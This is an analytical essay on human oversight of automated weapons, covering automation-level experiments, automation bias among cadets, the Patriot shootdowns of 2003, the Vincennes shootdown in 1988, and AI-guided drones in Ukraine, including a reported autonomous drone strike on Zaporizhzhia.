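- **Level 6:** it kept the timeline, without those recommendations, and armed and fired on schedule unless the operator vetoed the action, with up to 30 seconds' notice.

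When the plan changed often, performance scores were lowest at level 4 and highest at level 6, a statistically significant difference. Level 6 was not significantly better than levels 1 and 2. When the plan changed less often, scores did not differ significantly across levels.

Mitchell and colleagues trace the trouble at level 4 to the highlighting of busy periods. Operators who saw it tried to perfect the whole schedule, repeatedly asking to delay attacks, and neglected drones that needed immediate attention. Level 2 operators also shared the work with the computer, but without this distraction. The level 4 result therefore gives only limited support to the claim that intermediate automation is worst. A badly timed recommendation can apparently be worse than none, but a different kind of advice might not cause this problem.

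The experiment also had only 12 participants, three at each level, so one unusually good or bad operator could have changed the ranking.

Operators destroyed eight targets that commanders had removed from the plan, seven of them in the sessions with frequent changes. In each case, the operator had not acted on the message removing the target. According to the study's summary, level 6 had more of these errors, but the statistical test found no significant difference between the levels. The chart for the busier sessions suggests more errors at levels 1 and 6 than at the two levels in between. Eight errors are too few to show whether a machine that fires unless vetoed is more dangerous than an operator firing by hand.

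Level 6 here was also probably not an autonomous weapon, because people had assigned every target in advance and the computer only timed the shots, which a semiautonomous weapon may also do. The experiment tested only a veto over firing at an assigned target, which is a different task from a veto over the choice of target.

Perhaps the most useful result is that between 63% and 72% of the time drones spent waiting for help was due to the operator not noticing that a drone needed attention. Much less was due to the operator giving instructions or dealing with another drone first. More automation reduced the time spent giving instructions but did not reliably make operators notice problems sooner. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that there is a limit to how many vehicles one person can supervise, however capable the vehicles are.

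### Are cadets harder to mislead?

Students in an engineering class may trust a computer more or less than soldiers would. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. In May 2025, 236 cadets completed a survey experiment that members of the public had taken in 2022. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the public sample of 9,000 in nine countries, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university.

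The participants saw pictures of aircraft and had to identify each as their own military's or an enemy's, using the wing taper, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether the recommendation was right. They also told participants either that its source had undergone extensive testing or that testing was still under way.

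The cadets showed less automation bias than the public. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer recommended by the AI 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right, so nobody could make this mistake. In rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

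The cadets also paid more attention than the public to what they had heard about testing. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the source was well tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the public changed theirs about equally often either way. A careful operator should behave as the cadets did, but in a real unit the operator would depend on someone else to describe the testing honestly.

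Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. Other explanations are possible. The public took the survey three years earlier, before most people had used an AI chatbot, and the sample covered nine countries rather than one. The cadets also got 77% of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has a fairly good reason to accept advice, so some of what looks like bias in the public could be sensible uncertainty. The difference between the groups remained after adjustment for practice scores, but a five-picture test is a rough measure of skill.

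The study also measured the opposite error, rejecting correct AI advice, and found almost no difference between cadets (44.4%) and the public (45.1%). These figures are hard to take literally, because only about half of the advice was correct and both groups would have had to reject about nine-tenths of that half. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to it, so the figures probably include many people whose first answer was already correct. The result on wrong advice does not have this problem, because it counts switches to a wrong answer.

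Even if training explains the cadets' advantage, it may not protect operators from a bad interface. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 brief that Kahn co-wrote for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws on the different design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing. It concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. The cadet experiment showed everyone the same interface, so it cannot separate the effect of training from the effect of interface design.

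### What the laboratory leaves out

None of these participants was in danger or could kill anyone. The best operator in the four-drone experiment won $50, and the cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of their course total. Fear might make an operator check a recommendation more carefully, or accept the first answer that seems to offer safety. The experiments cannot show which effect would be stronger.

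The sessions were also short and busy. Hancock's pilots flew for 24 minutes and saw a target about once a minute, and he notes that real targets are much rarer. The four-drone simulation ran at about four times normal speed to fit an attack lasting hours into 30 minutes. Cummings and colleagues write that military work often involves long periods of inactivity and then a burst of decisions. The experiments therefore probably underestimate the problems caused by leaving people to monitor.

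Real operators would also have advantages. They train for much longer than the students' hour or two, and many work in crews whose members can question each other. A crew might catch an error that one person would miss, but its members might also assume that someone else had checked. These experiments mostly tested people one at a time, and Kahn and colleagues suggest testing teams next.

The experiments leave out an enemy who tries to deceive the software, which may be their most serious omission for weapons. In the laboratory, the experimenter decides when the automation will fail, and its mistakes are unrelated to how tired or busy the operator is. An enemy who learns what the software misses can cause the same mistake repeatedly, including when the operator is already overloaded. In the made-up example above, more automation was better as long as it failed in fewer than one case in six.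 A weapon might easily meet that standard in testing and during months of quiet service, then fall far short of it during an attack.

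## What went wrong with Patriot in 2003 and Aegis in 1988?

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. In both cases Patriot's computer reported an incoming missile that did not exist. One crew believed the report and fired. The other launch followed an order meant only to ready the launchers. In 1988 the data from another air-defence system, Aegis, were largely correct, but the crew of an American cruiser misread them and shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. All these crews faced danger and confusion that laboratory experiments do not reproduce.

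### Who does what in a Patriot battery

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, a van where two people run the engagement. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. When the radar detects an object, the computer classifies it by its flight path and other signs. One sign is whether it answers an IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal, a coded radio message that a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically. The operators see the classification as a symbol on a screen, add what they know from other sources, and judge whether the rules allow them to fire.

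Patriot has a semiautonomous mode and a supervised autonomous mode. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, calls the first semiautomatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and the second automatic mode, in which Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes the operator can abort a missile in flight.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. A contractor's engineer told him that the logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have tolerated a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and objects are harder to identify. Its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement, and when Patriot entered service in 1984, the army told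 crews not to use that mode.

This changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when crews switched to automatic mode because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to take part in every step. Official figures credited Patriot with destroying 79% of the missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) cites a congressional report that put the share below 9%. Anecdotal reports also described near misses with friendly aircraft. The army nevertheless came to trust the automatic mode, and CSET found that official guidance made it the default by 2002.

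### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq had just begun its descent to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw it displayed as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The aircraft did not answer the identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. The crew fired in self-defence, and their missile killed the pilot and navigator.

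The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide rather than the threat known to exist in Iraq, and the descending Tornado met them. If the Patriot crew had waited before firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

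The crew had few ways to check the symbol. Their encrypted IFF equipment worked, but the Tornado's had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. A power failure might have disabled that form too, but the inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider picture of friendly aircraft. The inquiry says the battery was operating "autonomously", meaning that it was cut off from headquarters, not that it fired by itself.

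Sources disagree on how long the crew had to decide. The British inquiry puts it at about a minute, and Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, but neither source explains the gap. A minute might have been long enough to ask the neighbouring battery about the aircraft, but in less than ten seconds the crew could only trust the symbol or hold fire.

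In the British account, the crew launched the missile, which suggests that a person approved the shot. CSET notes that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semiautomatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. The existing procedures were part of the problem, since American investigators concluded that the crew had followed them and the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

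### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before Patriot fired again, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The weapon could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). Patriot falsely detected a ballistic missile, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.

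The weapon would fire without anyone's approval only when it was set to both automatic and ready, and the order produced that combination. Hawley writes that the tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot, in the heat of the moment, what the order would do. This is the mode confusion described earlier, with the added difficulty that the director gave the order from headquarters while the batteries were elsewhere.

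Hawley believes the crew never knew they were shooting at an aircraft. The interceptor switches on its own seeker as it approaches the expected target. In his account, the seeker searched for a ballistic missile that wasn't there and found the F/A-18. His 2007 report instead describes the aircraft as misclassified, which would be a different fault. An army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch, because it thought the director had enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. He does not say how long the director had to abort the missile.

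### What the 18% figure measures

American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Two out of 11 is 18%, a rate Hawley calls unacceptable.

The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000, so the 18% figure does not mean that Patriot endangered 18% of friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005) pointed out that the 60 batteries in the area could have had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. Even a tiny chance of error each time could produce an accident.

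The 18% also depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Patriot had engaged 900 missiles instead of nine and still shot down two friendly aircraft during the same 41,000 sorties, the rate would have been 0.2%, but friendly pilots would have been in just as much danger. The sample is also tiny. Without the second accident, the rate would have been 10%.

However, 18% is closer to what an operator needs to know when deciding whether to approve a shot. A "hostile" symbol deserves more suspicion when there are thousands of friendly flights for each enemy missile than it does during a mass missile attack, but Patriot crews had learned to trust it in both situations.

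The figure leaves out a third friendly-fire incident. On 25 March, according to Bode and Watts, a Patriot battery locked its radar onto an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the battery. Patriot did not fire, so the incident does not count as one of its engagements. Patriot did well at its main job of intercepting missiles. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine interceptions successful and the ninth probably so.

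### From operators to supervisors

After the accidents, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the army's air-defence centre, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent much of the summer and autumn of 2004 reading inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching Patriot crews train.

They found that over 25 years, as engineers added automation, operators had gradually gone from running engagements to supervising a computer that ran them. But designers paid little attention to which tasks this left for people, whether people could do them, or how to train for them. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft. Developers assumed that operators would make up for this but never tested the assumption, and training did not cover the known weaknesses.

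Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) report in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* that an army board criticised this training for relying on "rote drills". A drill teaches operators how to respond when the symbol is right, but gives them little practice in noticing when it is wrong. The army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

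Hawley also blames his own profession. Human-factors specialists had assessed Patriot for 20 years, mostly by examining controls, displays and symbols and by giving users questionnaires. These methods suited a manually operated weapon. Specialists could have found every symbol easy to read without noticing that operators were losing the ability to supervise the computer.

Hawley concludes that an inadequately trained crew makes an automated weapon fully automatic in practice. An operator who approves every recommendation adds a delay but no judgement, yet Patriot in semiautomatic mode is still formally a semiautonomous weapon. Hawley exaggerates slightly, since even a poorly trained operator can obey an order from headquarters to hold fire. But he identifies a real weakness in classifying weapons by who presses the button.

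Hawley had warned the army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. By his account, an investigator told him the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. Having given that warning, Hawley may have been too ready to see the accidents as confirmation. But the Defense Science Board, which finished its own investigation months before he briefed Vane, also wanted more operator control and changes to software, displays and training.

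### The "dangerous middle ground"

Hawley takes this phrase from a 2007 book by the design researcher Donald Norman. It refers to the region between manual control and "full and reliable automation", where operators have the problem Bainbridge described. They lose practice and attention but must still step in when something unusual happens.

Removing the operators would not have made Patriot reliable enough to leave the middle ground in 2003, because the computer would have made the same mistakes with nobody to stop it. The Tornado met the criteria for a missile and the false track looked like a real attack, so a fully automatic Patriot would probably have fired at both.

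Returning to manual control is not a general solution either. Hawley supports a high level of automation against a mass ballistic missile attack, which could overwhelm operators who trust the machine too little. He thought from the start that automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. The right amount of automation therefore depends on the target, and in 2003 Patriot had to detect missiles while many friendly aircraft were flying.

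### What the fixes achieved

The first fix, keeping launchers on standby, contributed to the second accident. The US Air Force, which controls Patriot's operations, then barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Patriot did not fire again in that campaign, so it shot down no more friendly aircraft. But approval often takes longer than the time available to intercept a ballistic missile, and it was lucky that no more missiles came. The restriction was still in place in 2017.

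The army also revised Patriot's software and tried out a larger command team at battalion level, because it no longer considered two people in a van enough. In a 2006 test of these changes, mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. The test crews had not reached their training goals, so the test doesn't show whether the changes would have worked with fully trained crews. Army evaluators concluded, however, that the new version demanded more of operators than the army's training standard provided.

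Instructors also added incidents like those of 2003 to training and taught operators to question the computer's classification of a track. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were not much longer and that soldiers still left the job before becoming proficient. He also reported that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. He gives no numbers, so it is unclear whether the mistakes had become rarer.

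On the British side, reviewers recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off and adding a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. A warning might have saved the Tornado without any change to Patriot, because the crew did not know their IFF had failed, and procedures existed for flying with a broken one.

### The Vincennes and Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The ship carried Aegis, which combines radar, computers, displays and missiles. The airliner flew towards the Vincennes and did not answer radio warnings. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, had less than five minutes to decide what to do.

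The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crowe wrote that Aegis had performed as designed and that its sensor data were accurate. The crew made two main mistakes in interpreting those data.

First, the crew misidentified the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter. A sailor had picked up an IFF code that Iranian F-14s used, but the airliner was not transmitting it. The sailor had aimed the IFF equipment at the area around Bandar Abbas, and the search area did not follow the selected aircraft unless someone kept moving it by hand. The code may therefore have come from another aircraft near the airfield.

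Second, a crew member reported that the aircraft was descending, as if to attack, when it was climbing. Three others agreed, though perhaps not independently. The first report came 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire. The inquiry could not explain the mistake. Bode and Watts suggest that a change of track number was involved. Aegis had automatically replaced the airliner's original number, 4474, and given that number to an American aircraft that was descending to land on a carrier. Anyone who then looked up 4474 would have seen the American aircraft's data instead of the airliner's.

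Crowe recommended that the navy look at showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen that the captain and senior officers used. An altitude reading shows only how high an aircraft is at one moment, so somebody has to compare readings to see whether it is climbing or descending, which is easy to get wrong during a gunfight. Crowe also thought that the captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest, and that the most important data should be on the large screen so that officers did not have to look back and forth between displays.

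According to Crowe's review, Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and the sensors gave no clear sign that this one was not an F-14. This contradicts CSET's claim that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian. So the crew drew the wrong conclusion from accurate measurements, rather than overruling a correct answer from the machine.

Crowe was not a neutral reviewer. He had first said publicly that the airliner was diving outside its air corridor, but investigators found that it was climbing inside the corridor, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Crowe concluded that Iran bore the main responsibility and that Rogers had acted reasonably. He doubted that knowing the correct altitude would have changed the decision, because the aircraft was still approaching, silent and close enough to attack.

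The best evidence against Rogers comes from another American ship, the USS Sides, whose officers had the same radar data through a data link. Its captain did not fire, because the aircraft was not behaving like a combat aircraft. The comparison is imperfect because the airliner was heading for the Vincennes, so Rogers had more to lose by waiting. But it shows that another crew could interpret the same data correctly in the time available.

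### Two services, similar machines

The army's Patriot and the navy's Aegis can divide the work in much the same ways, as CSET sets out.

| What the crew leaves to the machine | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking only; the crew identifies each object | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Identification | Automatic identification mode | Separate settings for sending IFF signals, assigning identities and removing false tracks |
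| Picking out threats; the crew fires | Semiautomatic engagement | "Auto SM" |
| Firing; the crew can stop it | Automatic engagement | "Auto-Special" |

The army made automatic engagement the default for Patriot and left supervision to a small crew, while the navy preferred to leave decisions to people. Several trained sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 navy training document warned that IFF equipment might well be faulty.

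The same document told sailors to send aircraft to look at anything that did not answer, but to assume it was an enemy if time was short. Similarly, the Tornado's lack of an answer counted towards its classification as hostile. A person following such a rule may be no more cautious than a computer following it.

Three shootdowns, one in 1988 and two in 2003, in different kinds of fighting, are not enough to show that one service's approach is safer. The navy's approach did not prevent the airliner shootdown, which killed almost a hundred times as many people as the two Patriot accidents together. But both services seem to have moved towards better human judgement afterwards. The army modelled its larger battalion team on the navy's combat information centre. After more than ten years of research, the navy decided that Aegis crews should train as teams and practise making decisions in situations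 that no drill covers, according to Hawley and colleagues. It also changed the Aegis interface.

### Which causes mattered most?

When the British government published its findings on the Tornado shootdown, defence minister Caplin (2004) said no single cause was to blame. That is true of all three shootdowns, but the causes did not have equal weight in each.

In the Tornado shootdown, the classification software and the command arrangements probably mattered most. Narrower classification criteria might have prevented the false alarm. Working communications would have let the crew see more of the friendly traffic, and planners could have routed returning aircraft away from Patriot batteries. There is less evidence that the display contributed. The British inquiry did not list it among the contributory factors, though the Defense Science Board thought that Patriot's displays in general were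 poorly suited to the war. The crew had completed their training, but it had taught them to recognise generic threats and not false alarms.

The F/A-18 accident is the strongest example of an interface failure, if "interface" includes procedures and commands as well as screens. The tactical director gave an order whose effect on the weapon differed from what a person would understand it to mean. Commanders share the blame because they had added the standby rule during a war. Better classification criteria might not have helped, since the fault began with radar interference.

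People classified Flight 655, so classification software was not to blame. The IFF control, the missing climb indicator and the stress of a first battle with a new system all made mistakes easier to make. How much the display mattered depends on whether Rogers would have held fire if he had known the aircraft was climbing. Crowe thought he would still have fired, but the decision on the Sides makes it at least plausible that he would have held fire.

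Bode and Watts argue that blaming "human error" hides how the technology shaped the crew's choices. This is a fair criticism of the army board that wanted to reprimand the tactical director. But blaming the technology alone would excuse the people who left IFF codes unloaded, kept training short and ignored test results.

More caution from operators would also have carried risk. The Patriot crew would have been right to wait on the night they shot down the Tornado, but if the symbol had been correct, waiting could have got them killed.

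## How do drones that finish their own attacks share the work?

Unlike a Patriot operator, who can abort a missile in flight, the pilot of a small attack drone in Ukraine may be unable to call off an attack, because jamming often cuts the radio link before the drone reaches its target. The Russian and Ukrainian armies have responded by leaving the last seconds to software. The pilot flies the drone, finds a target and marks it on a screen. The drone then steers itself into the marked object, even if the link fails. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy, and both sides use it routinely, according to the Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

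These drones are semiautonomous because a person selects the target. But drones with much the same cameras and computers have begun to select targets themselves, and one reportedly killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

### From "Aim" to "Attacking"

The usual weapon is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which the pilot flies by watching video from its camera. According to the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, the pilot can mark anything on the screen, from a bunker to a single soldier, but only while the video lasts. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) wrote that such drones still needed an operator to identify the target.

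A video feed that Russian forces reportedly intercepted from a Ukrainian drone shows the steps on the pilot's screen. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* relays an analysis of the clip. The signal dropped out several times early on. At 56 seconds, a menu appeared with a message that the drone was waiting for the pilot to confirm a target. By 1 minute 2 seconds, the word "Aim" had changed to "Attacking", and the drone had locked on and needed nothing more from the pilot.

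The pilot had about six seconds between the prompt and the attack to check that the lock was on the right object, but may have been studying the target for much longer. One clip can't show how typical this timing is.

In the terms used earlier, the pilot trades control to the machine and may never get it back. Sometimes the pilot chooses when to do this by letting go of the controls. At other times the link fails after the pilot has marked a target, and the machine takes over whether or not the pilot is ready. If the link fails before the pilot marks a target, the software has nothing to follow and the attack may fail, so a pilot who expects jamming has a reason to mark one early.

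This handover is simpler than many of those discussed so far, because the pilot rarely has to take over from the machine halfway through a dive. The interface therefore does not have to show what the software was doing or why it stopped, but it does have to give the pilot everything they need before the lock, since there may be no picture afterwards.

### A decision that gets older

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, interviewed Ukrainian officers and drone makers for *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. It reports that the distance at which drones can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and to 2 kilometres in the best conditions.

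Suppose a drone flies at 90 kilometres an hour towards a parked vehicle. From 300 metres it arrives in 12 seconds, and from 2 kilometres in 80. A person walking normally covers about 17 metres in 12 seconds and 110 metres in 80, so someone who was far from the vehicle when the pilot confirmed the attack could be beside it when the drone hits. Through the same lens, the vehicle also looks less than a sixth as wide from 2 kilometres as from 300 metres. Locking on from farther away therefore makes the drone less dependent on the radio link, but the pilot has to decide sooner and with a worse view.

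The Kyiv Independent describes a trial in western Ukraine in which this gap was much wider. A reconnaissance drone photographed a car from every angle, and a cheap attack drone then used the pictures to find it. Rain blurred the attack drone's camera, and the drone strayed off course for some 20 minutes before correcting itself, while its operators left the controls alone. They could wait because they were on a training ground. In a real attack, they would have had to judge whether the drone was recovering or heading for something else. The drone was still semiautonomous because people had chosen the particular car, but the photographs they had used to choose it were going out of date.

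CSIS says that operators can override the automatic functions. But an override has to reach the drone, and the drone keeps attacking when radio messages do not get through. If video and commands use separate links, the pilot may also lose one before the other. A pilot who loses only the command link can see a mistake happening but cannot stop it, while one who loses only the video can still call off the attack but has no new reason to. A pilot who sees only a "signal lost" warning would not know which link had failed.

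A designer could make the drone break off its attack whenever it loses contact. This would restore the pilot's control but remove the main reason for having the software.

### Holding on to the right object

Simple tracking software follows a patch of the image and can lose a target that passes through shadows or trees. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian maker of guidance modules, told the Kyiv Independent that his software recognises the target itself in those conditions.

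If the lock fails, the pilot can see that it has gone. A lock that moves to another object is worse, because the marker may still be on the screen and the status may still read "Attacking". Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail in obvious ways applies here, but a pilot can notice even an obvious failure only while the video lasts.

Software may also move the mark on purpose. DroneXL, a trade publication drawing on a New York Times report from June 2026, describes a demonstration by the Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall in which a minivan drove in and out of trees. The pilot marked points near the van, and the software shifted the aim onto it. This helps because it is hard to place a mark exactly on a moving vehicle from a moving drone. But the software has to infer which object the pilot meant, which is easy when there is one van in a clearing. If an ambulance is parked next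 to an army truck, a small correction could change the target, and the pilot would have to notice this before handing over control.

The pilot may not know what the drone hit. The drone's video ends on impact, and if the signal is lost earlier, the pilot knows only what they were aiming at. Ukrainian drone crews are still expected to record their results. They filed over 3 million reports on strike missions between March and the end of September 2026, according to UA.News' *In September, Mission Control recorded more than 1.8 million mission results* (2026). If no other drone filmed the strike, the crew may have to infer the result, and an attack on the wrong object after the video was lost would be especially hard to discover.

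### How well does it work?

Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that in preliminary results from one brigade, hit rates rose from 20% to 80% with his company's products. According to the Hindustan Times, the company also says its module raises hit rates two to five times. Both figures come from the seller. CSIS gives a similar range, from 10–20% without automatic navigation to 70–80% with it, but the people it interviewed included manufacturers. It also says this makes success three to four times more likely, although its percentages work out to 3.5 to 8 times.

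Even if the figures are right, they measure only whether drones reached their targets, not how often pilots marked the wrong thing or wanted to abort and could not.

Ukraine ran a more systematic test in September 2026. Seven companies each had up to three attempts. A drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Six companies managed at least two hits, and the government recommended their products for purchase, according to *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. (Brave1 is the government's programme for supporting defence technology.)

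The pass mark of two hits in three attempts was lenient. A drone that hits half the time has an even chance of passing, and one that hits four times out of five passes about nine times out of ten. If all seven products hit only half the time, the chance of six or more passing would be one in 16, so the group as a whole was probably better than that. The published criteria cover only hits. They do not cover calling off an attack or ignoring a second vehicle that the pilot did not want to strike.

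It is also unclear who selected the vehicle. LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026) says the drones had to acquire it "independently", which could mean that software followed a vehicle the pilot had marked or found it unaided. The ministry says a human still decides to carry out a strike. In LB.ua's translation, the human decides to "employ" the AI, which is a weaker assurance because someone can decide to use a drone without choosing its target.

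The ministry also says that successful strikes using AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of the year, but it gives no starting figure, so the number of strikes is unclear. UA.News reports that missions of all kinds recorded in the military's reporting system rose more than ninefold over roughly the same months, from about 196,000 a month to over 1.8 million. If the ministry counted AI-guided strikes in that system, much of the increase could reflect better record-keeping, and AI's share of missions may hardly have changed. The army also had more drones, with deliveries almost 3.7 times those in the same period of 2025, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026). AI guidance has probably spread quickly, but the tenfold figure is weak evidence of how quickly.

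### When software sees the target first

In interceptor drones, which hunt other drones, the software can find the target instead of the pilot. In SkyFall's demonstration, software detected a decoy of a Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, well before the pilot could have. It marked the decoy on the screen with a green square. The pilot flew closer until the shape was clear, ordered the interceptor to follow the decoy and let go of the controls. The interceptor steered itself, and the pilot pressed a button for the final strike.

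The pilot of an ordinary FPV drone searches the picture and tells the software which object matters. An interceptor pilot may begin with an object the software has already picked out, and is then less likely to notice one the software missed. The pilot still confirms the target, and SkyFall's sequence sensibly places this step after the pilot has a better view of it. By June 2026, SkyFall said its interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes since the previous November, among thousands of interceptions in all.

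A system from another Ukrainian company, MaXon, seems to put the steps in a different order. As DroneXL describes it, the operator selects a target and authorises the attack, and the interceptor then flies out, identifies the target and homes in. The operator therefore approves the attack before the interceptor makes its own identification, rather like a fighter pilot firing beyond visual range. DroneXL doesn't say what the operator sees if the interceptor identifies the target differently. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, said that the system automated 95% of an interception, but this figure is not much help in judging the operator's role because the remaining 5% includes the choice of target.

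Faster targets give companies a reason to automate more. Russia launched about 450 drones with speeds of 240 to 500 kilometres an hour in June 2026 and about 2,850 in August, according to Ukrainian military data in The Straits Times' *Ukraine races to counter Russia's jet-powered drone attacks*. A typical Shahed flies at less than 200 kilometres an hour. An attacking drone takes 18 seconds to cover a kilometre at 200 kilometres an hour and just over seven seconds at 500. In tests in July, many new interceptors were hard to control at speeds that sometimes exceeded 400 kilometres an hour, and some crashed.

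SkyFall is testing a system that launches interceptors automatically when radar detects an attack. One pilot could then oversee several interceptions, but during a mass attack, targets might arrive faster than anyone could approve attacks on them. DroneXL notes that nobody has said publicly what would happen to the approval step in that case.

SkyFall also tried this approach on people in the same exercise. Members of its team walked around a clearing pretending to be Russian soldiers, and a drone's software located one of them and waited for the pilot to order a strike or stand down. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent that software could tell a tank from a human but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. In June 2026, DroneXL still described telling friend from enemy by camera as an unsolved problem. The pilot therefore has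 to judge whether the person is an enemy soldier, possibly from the same poor picture the software has.

### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front. One struck the wall of a nearby apartment building and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators concluded that no human had been steering, according to a New York Times investigation published on 24 August.

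Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives the experts' reasons. The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator and transmitted no radio signals. A small commercial computer inside held images of the terrain and code that, the experts said, showed what kinds of object the drone would attack. They believe operators sent the drone to the station, where its software was to pick the final target, probably propane tanks.

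A missing antenna would not prove that a drone chose its own target, because a drone can also fly a programmed route to a fixed point. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, makes this point and treats the code as the more important evidence. Bondar called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians, but in the Polish account she adds that this holds only if the findings are confirmed. The investigators came from one side of the war. The reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article. There is fairly good evidence that Russia was using drones that could choose their own targets, and somewhat weaker evidence about what this drone did.

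According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the drone failed to get round a building beside the station, so the immediate cause of the deaths was a steering error. The software probably did not select the people who died. A pilot with a working video link might have seen and avoided the building, but would have been less likely to spare the station, since Russian operators had chosen it as the destination.

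The sources also differ on how much those operators chose. The Hindustan Times says they sent the drone to an area without designating a target, while Meduza and The Insider say they sent it to a particular petrol station. If the station was the target, the software may only have decided which part of it to hit, as a homing missile might. If the target was whichever propane tank the software recognised, the software chose the target and the drone was an autonomous weapon. The second reading seems better to me if the drone would have attacked similar tanks in a neighbouring yard, but the published accounts do not say whether it would.

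### The test in Sweden

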